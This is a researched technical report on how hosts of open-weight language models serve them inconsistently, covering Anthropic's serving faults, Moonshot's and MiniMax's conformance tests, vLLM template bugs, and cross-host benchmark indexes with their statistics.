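Operators' reports are the best available evidence about causes, but the strength of that evidence varies even within one report. Anthropic could reproduce the top-k fault in Haiku 3.5, trace it to particular code and remove it, which is close to an experiment. For Sonnet 4, it only suspected the fault and rolled back as a precaution. First accounts may also be revised. In the status log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had found and resolved two issues. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them, and rolled that model back the same day.

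Operators choose which serving faults to describe, so their reports cannot be used to estimate how common such faults are. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure". The company made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems, and by then many customers were angry. A fault that nobody complains about is much less likely to get a public explanation. For example, Anthropic found and patched the dropped-token bug of December 2024, and described it in the September report because it helped to explain a later, larger failure.

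The published percentages do not combine into a single fault rate. Anthropic counted requests to one model in its worst hour, and separately the users who received at least one misrouted message, while OpenAI counted sessions over an unspecified period. One session can contain hundreds of requests, so OpenAI's 0.25% of sessions is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.8% of requests. The reports do provide a minimum for how common such faults are. Anthropic's own service misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests for about a month in the third quarter of 2025, even though the company was well funded, was serving its own model and had strong reasons to serve it well.

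The companies that publish fault reports do not necessarily have the most faults, since they may have looked harder for them. All the reports described here come from developers serving their own models. An independent host with dozens of open-weight models has the same opportunities for error and knows less about how each model should behave. It also inherits any bugs in the engine it uses, such as those in vLLM's handling of tool calls. Customers can infer almost nothing about how often such a host's endpoints go wrong from its lack of incident reports.

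## Conformance tests that developers publish for hosts

An independent host may not realise that it is serving a model badly. The model's developer is better placed to find out because it can send the same requests to the host and to its own trusted copy of the model. A *conformance test* is a fixed set of requests for making this comparison. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, published one for Kimi K2 in 2025. The model's performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

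### How the K2 Vendor Verifier scores a host

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* covers only tool calls, which are a sensible place to look for faults. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, points out that models learn specific tool-calling conventions in training, and that hosts can cause unpredictable, hard-to-diagnose failures by getting these conventions slightly wrong.

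The full test has 4,000 requests. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a public version with half of them, all for the reasoning model K2 Thinking. Each request is a conversation plus a list of tools that the model may use. The dataset treats whatever Moonshot's API did when the company recorded it as the right answer. In one example, a user shares the text of some phone screenshots from an image-making app and talks about enlightenment, and the model can search the web or fetch a page. Moonshot's API answered in words, so the dataset marks this as a request that should not trigger a tool, although another sensible assistant might have searched.

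The tester sends every request to a host and computes two scores. *Trigger similarity* measures how well the host's decisions to call a tool match Moonshot's. *Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments have the form the tool's definition requires, such as a list of search queries where it calls for a list.

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests and gets these results:

| | Moonshot's API called a tool | Moonshot's API did not |
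|---|---|---|
| Host called a tool | 24 | 6 |
| Host did not | 8 | 62 |

The host made 30 calls, and 24 of them matched one of Moonshot's, so its precision is 24/30, or 80%. Moonshot made 32 calls and the host matched 24 of those, so its recall is 24/32, or 75%. Trigger similarity is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 24}{30 + 32} \approx 77\%$$

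The F1 score excludes, by design, the 62 requests where neither endpoint called a tool. A broken host that never called a tool would agree with Moonshot on 68 of the 100 requests, but its F1 would be zero. If 27 of the original host's 30 calls had valid arguments, its schema accuracy would be 90%.

Neither score measures whether a host chose the right tool or made a relevant request. A host that searches the web where Moonshot's API fetched a page gets full credit for similarity, and a search for something irrelevant counts as valid if the query is in the right format. EvalScope keeps Moonshot's original calls in the dataset so that future measures can compare the content of calls.

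### Why Moonshot does not match itself

Moonshot's own API scores below 100% for similarity when the company reruns the test on it. For K2-0905, repeated official runs averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, and Moonshot treated anything above 80% as acceptable.

The main reason is probably sampling. Moonshot ran K2 Thinking at temperature 1, for example, so on a borderline request the model may call a tool in one run and answer directly in the next. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the model always calls a tool on 22, never does on 58, and is equally likely to do either on the other 20. Each run then contains about 32 calls. Two runs will both call a tool on the 22 certain requests and on about five of the 20 borderline ones, since each of those has a one-in-four chance of a call in both runs. The F1 is therefore about 27/32, or 84%. Real requests won't divide so neatly, but the average official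 score is about what one would expect if K2 were equally likely to call a tool or answer directly on a fifth of them.

Under these simplifying assumptions, chance moves the score of a full 4,000-request test by about 0.6 points from run to run. A host that scores 83% could easily be serving the model as well as Moonshot does. A host that scores 70% almost certainly behaves differently, though the score doesn't show why.

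For K2 Thinking, the rough pass mark is lower, at 73%, possibly because Moonshot saw more variation between its own runs of the reasoning model. But this mark is quite lenient. Moonshot's API called a tool on 1,958 requests, so an endpoint that called a tool on all 4,000 requests, regardless of their content, would score about 66%.

### The similarity scores in 2025

The first results showed large gaps. One host of Kimi K2 was 38.45 percentage points below the official implementation, as the blogger Nils Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, which puts its similarity at 61.55%. Another, undated set of scores appears in SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*. Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service scored 99.26%, and the hosts scored as follows:

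| Host | Similarity in the undated round |
|---|---|
| Novita | 92.87% |
| Groq | 89.39% |
| Fireworks | 88.83% |
| Nebius | 70.49% |
| Chutes | 49.12% |
| AtlasCloud | 48.93% |

These scores almost certainly come from an older formula. Moonshot's repeated runs score only 84% against each other on the F1 measure, so its Turbo service could hardly have reached 99% on it. The older formula may have compared the total number of tool calls. In one pair of runs, Moonshot's standard API made 1,286 and Turbo made 1,301, a difference of about 1%. A comparison of totals would miss a host that makes the right number of calls on the wrong requests.

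In a later round, for K2-0905, Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. Both had scored higher in the undated round, but Moonshot seems to have changed the measure in between, so the lower scores do not show that they got worse. Nebius's score was still very poor, because an endpoint that called a tool on every one of these requests would have scored about 48%.

### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

Even the official weights can produce poor scores like these, which may lead people to suspect that a host has heavily quantized or replaced the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer loaded the official K2-0905 weights into vLLM 0.11.0 and ran Moonshot's test. This setup made 218 valid tool calls, compared with well over 1,200 for Moonshot's API.

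The engineer first checked whether the problem lay in the model or in the software around it. The engineer wrote out the prompt separately using Moonshot's template, instead of letting vLLM write it, and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

vLLM was leaving off the end of the prompt. Kimi's template has an option that opens the assistant's turn to make the model reply. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only options that a template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra options. vLLM therefore dropped it without an error message. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. Neither piece of code was unreasonable on its own. Moonshot fixed the fault by naming the option explicitly,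 and the engineer also proposed a change to vLLM.

Another template fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that only calls a tool often has an empty text field. vLLM converted this empty text into a list containing one empty item, to give all messages the same internal structure. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the printed form of the list, including its brackets, into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle both text and lists.

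The parser fault came from the labels that identify tool calls. Kimi's format for a label is "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser couldn't find the full stop and discarded an otherwise valid call. The model was usually copying labels in a different style, which can appear in conversations imported from another system. Moonshot's API avoids the problem by renaming all the old labels before they reach the model. The Kimi team recommended that hosts do the same, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM.

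| Endpoint for K2-0905 | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| Moonshot's Turbo API | 1,301 | 1,301 | 0 |
| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

The post's text instead gives final counts of 971 valid calls and 316 errors, but 1,007 valid calls fits the published schema accuracy of 76%. With either count, valid calls more than quadrupled without any change to the weights.

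The corrected setup had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, which gives an F1 of 83.57%, above the lowest score in Moonshot's own repeated runs. By this measure, the model now called tools at the right times about as reliably on vLLM as on Moonshot's API.

It still produced far more invalid calls. K2 sometimes tried to call a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available, such as an image generator. The model has the same tendency on Moonshot's servers, but a component there called the Enforcer uses constrained sampling to rule out any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent, and the Kimi team was working with its developers to add one.

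### The developer as judge and competitor

Given the vLLM case, a schema accuracy of about 72% for K2-0905 is little evidence that a host had altered the model. In Moonshot AI's results for that round, the engines vLLM and SGLang scored 76.00% and 73.13%, and four hosts scored nearly the same: Volc (72.86%), Baseten (72.49%), AtlasCloud (72.44%) and Together (71.96%). These hosts were most likely running an ordinary engine without an Enforcer. A customer building an agent still has good reason to avoid an endpoint where over a quarter of the tool calls are invalid.

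The test therefore compares hosts with Moonshot's whole service, including software that did not come with the weights. A host could set up the official files perfectly and still score well below 100%. To judge whether a host is running the right model, it would be fairer to compare it with a reference deployment on the same engine, where neither side has the Enforcer.

Moonshot also sells access to Kimi and competes with the hosts it grades. The announcement that added K2 Thinking to the test also promoted Moonshot's own API, citing an evaluation by the testing company Andon Labs as confirmation that the official service gives a major boost to tool calling. Publishing the test requests reduces this conflict of interest, because anyone can rerun the test. An engineer outside Moonshot did so and found faults in the template that Moonshot had released. The company has more freedom in choosing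 what to test and where to set the pass mark, and it chose an area where its own API had an advantage.

By the K2 Thinking round, which Moonshot AI dates to 15 November 2025, at least one competitor had caught up with Moonshot in making valid tool calls. Fireworks made 1,703 calls, Moonshot's API made 1,958 and Turbo made 1,984, all of them valid. Fireworks called tools about 13% less often than Moonshot, so its similarity score could not have exceeded 93% even if every one of its calls had matched one of Moonshot's. Moonshot listed Turbo's similarity only as "at least 73%", which is sensible because the score varies by chance.

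### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

A tool-call test can miss faults in image processing or in long chains of reasoning. Moonshot released a broader suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside the model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces the suite to users' repeated reports of strange benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot made its API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. It also began checking that customers' programs send the model's earlier reasoning back correctly.

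That did not explain everything. On one benchmark, Moonshot found a large difference between its own API and a third party's, and tests of other hosts showed that such differences were widespread. The company worried that users who could not tell a weak model from a badly served one would lose trust in open models. Moonshot also has a commercial interest, because a host's mistakes can damage Kimi's reputation.

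The new suite has six checks, each aimed at a different part of the serving stack:

| Check | Task | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with various API settings | Failure to enforce the required temperature, top-p and similar limits |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | A broken image pipeline; this is a five-minute first test |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
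| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | KV-cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-call test described above | Wrong decisions to call tools, and invalid arguments |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing software as a coding agent | Failures over a complete agent session |

A host has to pass the pre-verification before starting the benchmarks. This saves effort, because a benchmark score means little if the endpoint ignores the requested temperature.

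The mathematics test is useful because its long answers give small errors more chances to matter. Suppose a KV-cache bug has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the answer at each token. It would ruin about 0.5% of 500-token answers, but 39% of 50,000-token answers. Kimi's reference score on AIME 2025 is 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, with an output limit of 98,304 tokens. With 30 problems, that makes 960 answers, and chance should move the average by no more than about 0.4 points. A score of 95% would therefore be too low to attribute to chance, although the cause could be a lower output limit rather than faulty arithmetic. The reference scores for the two image tests are 91.0% on OCRBench and 78.8% on MMMU Pro.

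The full suite takes much more computing than a quick check. Kimi completed it in about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. A host can reasonably run it before launching a model but probably not after every software update, even though the Claude incidents show that a routine update can introduce a fault. Moonshot did not release the SWE-Bench part because it depends on a separate sandbox for running code, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole suite. Moonshot said it was looking for lighter agent tests.

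Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models, so that they can find faults before customers do, and works with the makers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix root causes. Fixing faults upstream may achieve more than the scores themselves, because the template fault in vLLM could have affected any host that used the standard engine, and one correction could help all of them. Moonshot has also promised a public leaderboard to encourage hosts to compete on accuracy. Others have adopted the suite for their own evaluations, including NVIDIA, whose model card for Kimi K2.5 cites it as the method behind the multimodal results.

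### Hosts can recognise a public test

Publishing the requests lets outsiders repeat the test, but it also lets hosts prepare for it. A host may fix whatever the test measures and neglect everything else. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse problem, in which a dishonest host could pass every time by keeping a list of the published requests, sending anything on the list to a faithful copy of the model, and sending all other traffic to a cheaper one.

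Keeping the requests secret would help only for a while, because a host sees each request when it arrives and could save those that look like tests, or learn to recognise that type of request. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describe this as a threat but do not accuse any host of doing it. The low scores in 2025 are some evidence that hosts were not gaming Moonshot's test at the time, or were doing it badly. The risk grows as customers start to choose hosts by their scores.

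Statistical tests that compare an endpoint's output distribution with the reference do not need a fixed public test set, but they do not replace conformance tests. Wu and colleagues note that a deployment can look very close to the reference on short texts and still fail at tool calls, image processing or long agent tasks.

### Tests from OpenAI and MiniMax

OpenAI faced similar problems when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Durner's *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released* quotes Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, warning that "performance and correctness can vary a bit across providers and runtimes". The models used an unfamiliar format for reasoning and tool calls, and the entry for the guide "Verifying gpt-oss implementations" in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation says that getting the models to perform as expected might take some time.

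OpenAI put a compatibility test in the code repository for its gpt-oss models to help hosts check features such as their tool-calling templates. It also published evaluations that can run against any endpoint with a compatible interface. Willison (2025), in *TIL*, ran the AIME 2025 evaluation on gpt-oss-20b on his laptop. He first had to raise the default context-length limit, and the run took about 3.5 hours. The evaluation sent its questions through the ordinary chat interface, so a bad template or a short output limit could have lowered the score, just as it would have made a customer's answers worse.

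The two kinds of test catch different faults. Microsoft's Azure scored poorly in an independent comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts. Lucas Pickup of Azure confirmed to Willison that the cause was an old version of vLLM, which ignored the requested reasoning effort, "so all requests defaulted to medium". Microsoft had fixed the problem on all its servers by the day before Pickup replied. A test of tool-call formats could easily have missed this fault, because a model reasoning at medium effort still writes valid calls. A hard mathematics test at high effort would probably have revealed it.

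The host Fireworks AI blamed the release itself. It said that gpt-oss had tool-calling bugs, including one in the tokenizer logic, and that it had corrected the tokenizer bug and shared the fix. Fireworks then reran several tool-use benchmarks, averaging eight runs of each, and concluded that OpenAI had under-reported the model's results by 5 to 10%. Fireworks was advertising its own service, and it conceded that the test setup might explain part of the difference. But if it was right, the developer's numbers were a faulty standard. This would be a particular problem for a measure like trigger similarity, on which a host would score lower for departing from the developer's behaviour even where it had corrected a mistake.

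MiniMax, which also develops open-weight models, publishes a test for other companies' deployments of its M2 model. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version covering M2, M2.5 and M2.7, with 102 requests, some of them hundreds of thousands of characters long. MiniMax labels each relevant request with whether a tool call is expected, whereas Moonshot compares a host with the recorded behaviour of Moonshot's own API. MiniMax can therefore set a much higher pass mark. A correct deployment should match at least 98% of the labels and produce valid arguments at least 98% of the time.

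The remaining checks look for particular faults. One counts responses that contain reasoning but neither an answer nor a tool call, and a healthy endpoint should have none. EvalScope calls this the most common fault in deployment. The wrong parser or a low output limit could cause it. Another check catches hosts that rearrange the fields in a tool's definition, which changes the text given to the model. Others look for endless repetition and stray Cyrillic characters. The Cyrillic check uses questions such as when people in Japan give children New Year's money, and it would have missed the Thai and Chinese characters that Claude produced in August 2025. The test also has only 102 requests, so a fault that affects 1% of requests at random would have about a 36% chance of never appearing.

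### Passing on tool calls and refusing harmful requests

None of the checks in Moonshot's or MiniMax's suites measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A host serving a version of Kimi retrained to refuse nothing might pass all six of Moonshot's checks if the retraining had left the model's skills intact. A less deliberate change, such as dropping part of the system message, could also weaken a customer's safety instructions without affecting a mathematics score.

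There is some evidence that safety results can differ between serving stacks. Durner ran security evaluations on gpt-oss-20b using Hugging Face's Transformers software on an NVIDIA RTX 5090 chip and vLLM on an NVIDIA H100. The results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. Both the chip and the software changed, so it is unclear which was responsible, and this is one person's experiment with one small model. Hosts still have good reason to run the developer's safety tests on their own endpoints, even after passing every conformance test.

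## Benchmark comparisons of the same model across hosts

Independent testers can also check hosts by running the same benchmark on every endpoint that carries a model's name. Most of these testers don't sell the model, so they avoid the conflict of interest in Moonshot's tests, and a benchmark tests the whole service, from the chat template to the output limit. But benchmark scores are noisy, and it is often hard to tell from a low score which part of the service went wrong.

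### Eleven hosts of gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME 32 times on each of eleven hosts of gpt-oss-120b, always asking for high reasoning effort. Willison recorded the median scores on 15 August and again on 20 August, after some hosts had made fixes:

| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
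| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

The exam has 30 problems, so a median of 93.3% means 28 right answers in a typical run, and Azure's 80% means 24. If the model averages about 92%, chance can move a single run's score by around five points, but the median of 32 runs by only about one. Azure's gap was therefore much too large to be due to chance. Parasail's gap could have been due to chance, because the median moves in steps of a whole problem, so two hosts that average 27.4 and 27.6 right answers could have medians of 90.0% and 93.3%.

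Old vLLM code caused Azure's lower score by leaving every request at medium effort. The score of 80% fits this explanation because it lies between OpenAI's own results for low and high effort. The rerun is better evidence, since Azure scored the same as the leading hosts once Microsoft had fixed the fault, which makes another cause unlikely. Azure's weights could have been correct throughout.

Groq also caught up within days, though Willison gave no reason for its earlier score. He also had no explanation for Amazon's score, which fell by one problem between the two dates. He thought most of the hosts at 93.3% were running the latest vLLM. If so, their matching scores are weaker evidence than they look, because hosts that share an engine also share its bugs.

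CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, promised in a June 2025 press release that they would keep their original accuracy while running 4 to 12 times faster and costing 50 to 80% less. A typical run on its endpoint solved 11 of 30 problems, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Willison thought compression was part of the reason. How much it contributed can't be determined from the score alone, because a short output limit could also have made the model miss many problems.

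### Epoch AI's test of several models

The August test covered one model and one exam. In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared hosts of five open models: gpt-oss-120b at all three reasoning levels, GLM-4.6, a Qwen3 model and two versions of Kimi K2. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs per host. Epoch also tested GLM-4.6 on tau-bench Retail, which simulates customer service, with a second model playing the customer. It used the same host for both roles, so a fault could have affected either side of the conversation.

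Scores differed between hosts for every model, by amounts that varied from model to model. Epoch found these causes:

- Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit. This mostly affected GLM-4.6 when Epoch reached the hosts through OpenRouter, a gateway.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and, through OpenRouter, Fireworks returned empty or cut-off responses that had not reached the token limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras cut responses off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one.
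- A few responses ran past the test's ten-minute timeout.
- Occasionally the model repeated part of its response until it hit the limit.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

The Bedrock fault had the same symptom as Azure's but lay somewhere between the gateway and the host, so a customer who called Bedrock directly might never have seen it. Epoch also left some hosts out of particular comparisons because their output limits were too low for the benchmark. Gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly, and Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras allowed fewer.

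Most of these causes are unrelated to the quality of the model's reasoning, and their effect on the scores depended on how Epoch handled failed requests. It retried each one up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If 10% of a host's requests still fail and it answers 80% of the rest correctly, it scores 72% under this rule. When Epoch publishes scores for models, it normally retries until every request succeeds, which would give 80%. The 72% is more useful to a customer whose own program will run into the same errors, while the 80% is a better measure of whether the host is running the model correctly.

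Some failures are hard to recognise. In their survey of traffic on AI Ping, Li and colleagues often found responses that had the status code for success but were empty or contained only an error message. A test program that relies only on this code will mark an empty response as a wrong answer. Slow responses can also lower a score. Fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some hosts, compared with nearly 5% at others, but Li and colleagues did not publish the threshold they used. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that hosts differ enough to make routing worthwhile.

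The tester's choice of interface can also change scores on a single host. According to Epoch, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from its newer Responses interface, and MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. A comparison of many hosts more or less has to use the standard interface, which copies an older OpenAI design. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, on average, 12.2 supported a given model through an OpenAI-style interface and only 3.6 through an Anthropic-style one. Some models may therefore score lower in every host comparison than they would through the interface their developer recommends.

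Epoch's smaller gaps could also be due to chance. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, a single run can easily be off by three points, and an average of four runs by about 1.5, so two equally good hosts could differ by three or four points. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the spread was similar when it changed nothing.

Epoch found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6 than the more established Qwen3 model. It linked this to a general pattern of new models launching with bugs that engineers fix over time. This is plausible because gpt-oss and Kimi K2 had faults soon after their releases. But GLM-4.6 also had most of the rate-limit errors, so a capacity shortage probably caused some of the gap. OpenRouter paid for the requests that went through its platform, and Epoch kept editorial control.

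### How the Endpoint Accuracy Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a more systematic comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, on 4 August 2026. The company tests each endpoint against a reference deployment of its own. In the 2025 comparison, the natural standard was the score most hosts reached, so a bug common to all of them would have gone unnoticed.

The index combines three tests:

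| Test | Task | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | Calling tools, often over several turns | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning across documents totalling about 100,000 tokens | 25 | 10, later 25 |

For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's average accuracy *a* by the reference deployment's accuracy *r*, and then averages the three ratios:

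$$\text{Index} = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{a_{\text{tools}}}{r_{\text{tools}}} + \frac{a_{\text{science}}}{r_{\text{science}}} + \frac{a_{\text{long}}}{r_{\text{long}}}\right)$$

An endpoint that matches the reference on all three tests scores 100. An endpoint can score above 100, either by luck or because its setup works better than the reference.

Artificial Analysis estimates the uncertainty from the differences between repeats of the same test. If *n* repeats have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% confidence interval for their average is

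$$\bar{a} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier *t* is larger when there are fewer repeats, because few repeats give only a rough estimate of the true variation. It is about 4.3 for three repeats, 2.3 for ten and 2.1 for 25. The company combines the uncertainties of the three tests, adds the uncertainty of the reference, and checks whether the resulting interval includes 100. If the whole interval is below 100, the company reports the endpoint as below the reference.

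The tests use each endpoint's highest reasoning mode and its longest available output and context, so they show what an endpoint can do at its best settings. A customer who keeps the defaults may get worse answers. Artificial Analysis also picked harder questions for each subset and left out some kinds of tool-calling task that rarely show differences between endpoints. These choices make faults easier to detect, but they also mean that an index of 80 can't be read as a 20% loss on everyday requests, many of which are short and easy.

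### What lowered the scores

At the launch, output limits lowered GLM-5.2's scores the most. The endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference or less on the science questions. For both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference.

In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (9 November 2026), the reference deployment of GLM-5.3 answered 63.6% of the science questions correctly. An endpoint with a cap of 32,000 output tokens scored 24.8%, and one with a cap of 16,384 scored 7.6%. At another endpoint, the model got stuck in repetitive loops and usually reached the limit without an answer, so it scored 19.6%. Two endpoints for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash had caps of about 32,000 tokens, and about half of their responses reached the cap.

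An endpoint can also lose accuracy because the model stops reasoning early. Two endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash truncated no output but produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference. They scored 48.4% and 48.6% on the science questions, compared with 55.4% for the reference. This looks like a milder form of what happened at Azure, although token counts alone are not enough to confirm that.

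Tool-call failures mostly came from the software around the model. At the launch, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. In the November tests, two hosts of Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs as numbers where the tool's definition required text, so the calls failed even though the model had presumably chosen the right booking. Among the endpoints for GLM-5.3, one put arguments into a fixed order and dropped some, another corrupted parameter names, and a third returned structured data as plain text.

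Finally, some hosts ended requests after a fixed time or closed the connection before the model had finished. This removes the longest answers, which tend to come from the hardest questions. Only one endpoint scored below the reference on the science and long-context tests while showing neither cut-off output nor a visible drop in reasoning. Faulty arithmetic or altered weights could explain its lower scores, but so could several other things.

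Quantization had little to do with the low scores. Three endpoints served GLM-5.3 Flash in a 4-bit format and scored between 97.2 and 104.2, not significantly different from the 8-bit reference. A 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open also matched its 16-bit reference. A customer who chose a host by number format alone could have picked an 8-bit endpoint with a severe output limit over a 4-bit endpoint without one. Four endpoints are too few to show that 4-bit serving is generally harmless, especially since hosts sell only the quantized versions they consider good enough.

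### The results of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis measured the November results between 8 October and 4 November 2026. Of 103 endpoints, 24 were below the reference:

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
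| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |

If every endpoint had been as good as the reference, two or three of the 103 would still have fallen below it by chance, so most of the 24 must have real problems. But the errors are not fully independent, because all the endpoints for a model are compared with the same reference. If that reference scored unusually well by chance, several good hosts could fall below it together.

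The results only partly support Epoch's view that hosts serve new models worse. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 were in line with the reference, even though the model was less than three weeks old when testing ended, if the number in its name is a date. Five of the 16 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b were below the reference, although that model had been out for more than a year.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* names the hosts of that model. Earlier scores for many of them, from the index's launch in August, appear in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. Twelve endpoints are in both:

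| Host of gpt-oss-120b | August 2026 | October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% |
| Nebius | 97% | 102% |
| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% |
| SambaNova | 98% | 99% |
| Scaleway | 97% | 98% |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 98% |
| Azure | 93% | 97% |
| Parasail | 98% | 97% |
| Novita | 91% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% |
| Groq | 86% | 90% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose and Parasail's fell slightly, for an average gain of almost three points. It is unlikely that nearly every host improved its service in the same few months. Version 1.1 of the index corrected the answers to two long-context questions and introduced a new automatic grader, and a slightly lower score for the reference would have raised every host's score. Google's six-point rise is therefore weak evidence that Google fixed anything. Cloudflare, the lowest host in August at 70%, is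 missing from the later list, so the bottom of the range would have moved up even if no host had changed.

Amazon had one of the lowest scores for this model in August 2025 and the highest in both 2026 rounds. Google was near the bottom each time. A host's record with one model is also a poor guide to its other models. Together AI scored 81% for gpt-oss-120b in the autumn, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* puts it at 101% for Kimi K3, level with the best host. Even one company's endpoints for the same model can differ; in August, for example, DeepInfra's standard endpoint for gpt-oss-120b scored 97% and its faster "Turbo" endpoint scored 84%.

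The Kimi K3 page lists eleven hosts, from Databricks at 95% to Parasail and Together at 101%, with Kimi's own API at 100%. The endpoint that scored 91.0 in the November article has either left the list or scored higher on a retest. Most customers would hardly notice the remaining differences, at least on the kinds of tasks the index covers.

Price is a poor guide to accuracy. CoreWeave scored 100% and was the cheapest host of gpt-oss-120b, at about 7 cents per task in another of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. Cerebras scored 92% and charged 76 cents, though it was also by far the fastest, so its customers may have been paying for speed.

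### What the average hides

The index gives equal weight to three quite different abilities, so a serious fault in one of them can look minor. Take an endpoint for gpt-oss-120b that scores 22% on tool calling, where the reference scores 37%, and matches the reference on the other two tests. Its ratio for tool calling is 22/37, or about 59%, and its index is

$$\frac{59.5 + 100 + 100}{3} \approx 86$$

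A model served at an endpoint with an index of 86 can be much worse at some tasks and no worse at others. In this case, a customer who only asks science questions loses nothing, while one who builds an agent loses about two-fifths of the successful tool calls. Another endpoint could reach the same index with perfect tool calls and an output limit that ruins long reasoning.

In the November results, the two Muse Spark Open endpoints with faulty booking IDs lost about 15% of the reference's tool-calling accuracy, but each still had an index above 93. The GLM-5.3 endpoint that answered only 7.6% of the science questions had an index of at least 67, since no endpoint for that model scored lower. The score on the test closest to a reader's own use is therefore a better guide to choosing a host than the index.

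Hosts also differ in reliability, which is separate from the index. The page for gpt-oss-120b lists DeepInfra with an index of 98% and an error rate of 31.6%, and Google Vertex with an index of 78% and an error rate of 0.0%. The error rate counts errors, rate limits and timeouts during speed tests. If a tester counted every failed request as a wrong answer and never retried, DeepInfra's 98% would fall to about 67%, below Google's 78%.

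### How far to trust a small gap

An endpoint can be rated "in line with the reference" and still be less accurate than it. The index in version 1.1 has an average uncertainty of 4.3 points either way, so an endpoint whose true accuracy is 96% of the reference would pass more than half the time. To show that an endpoint is as good as the reference, a tester would first have to choose an acceptable loss, say 2%, and then show that the whole uncertainty interval lies above 98. With the average uncertainty, that would take a measured score of at least 102.3, which almost no endpoint reached.

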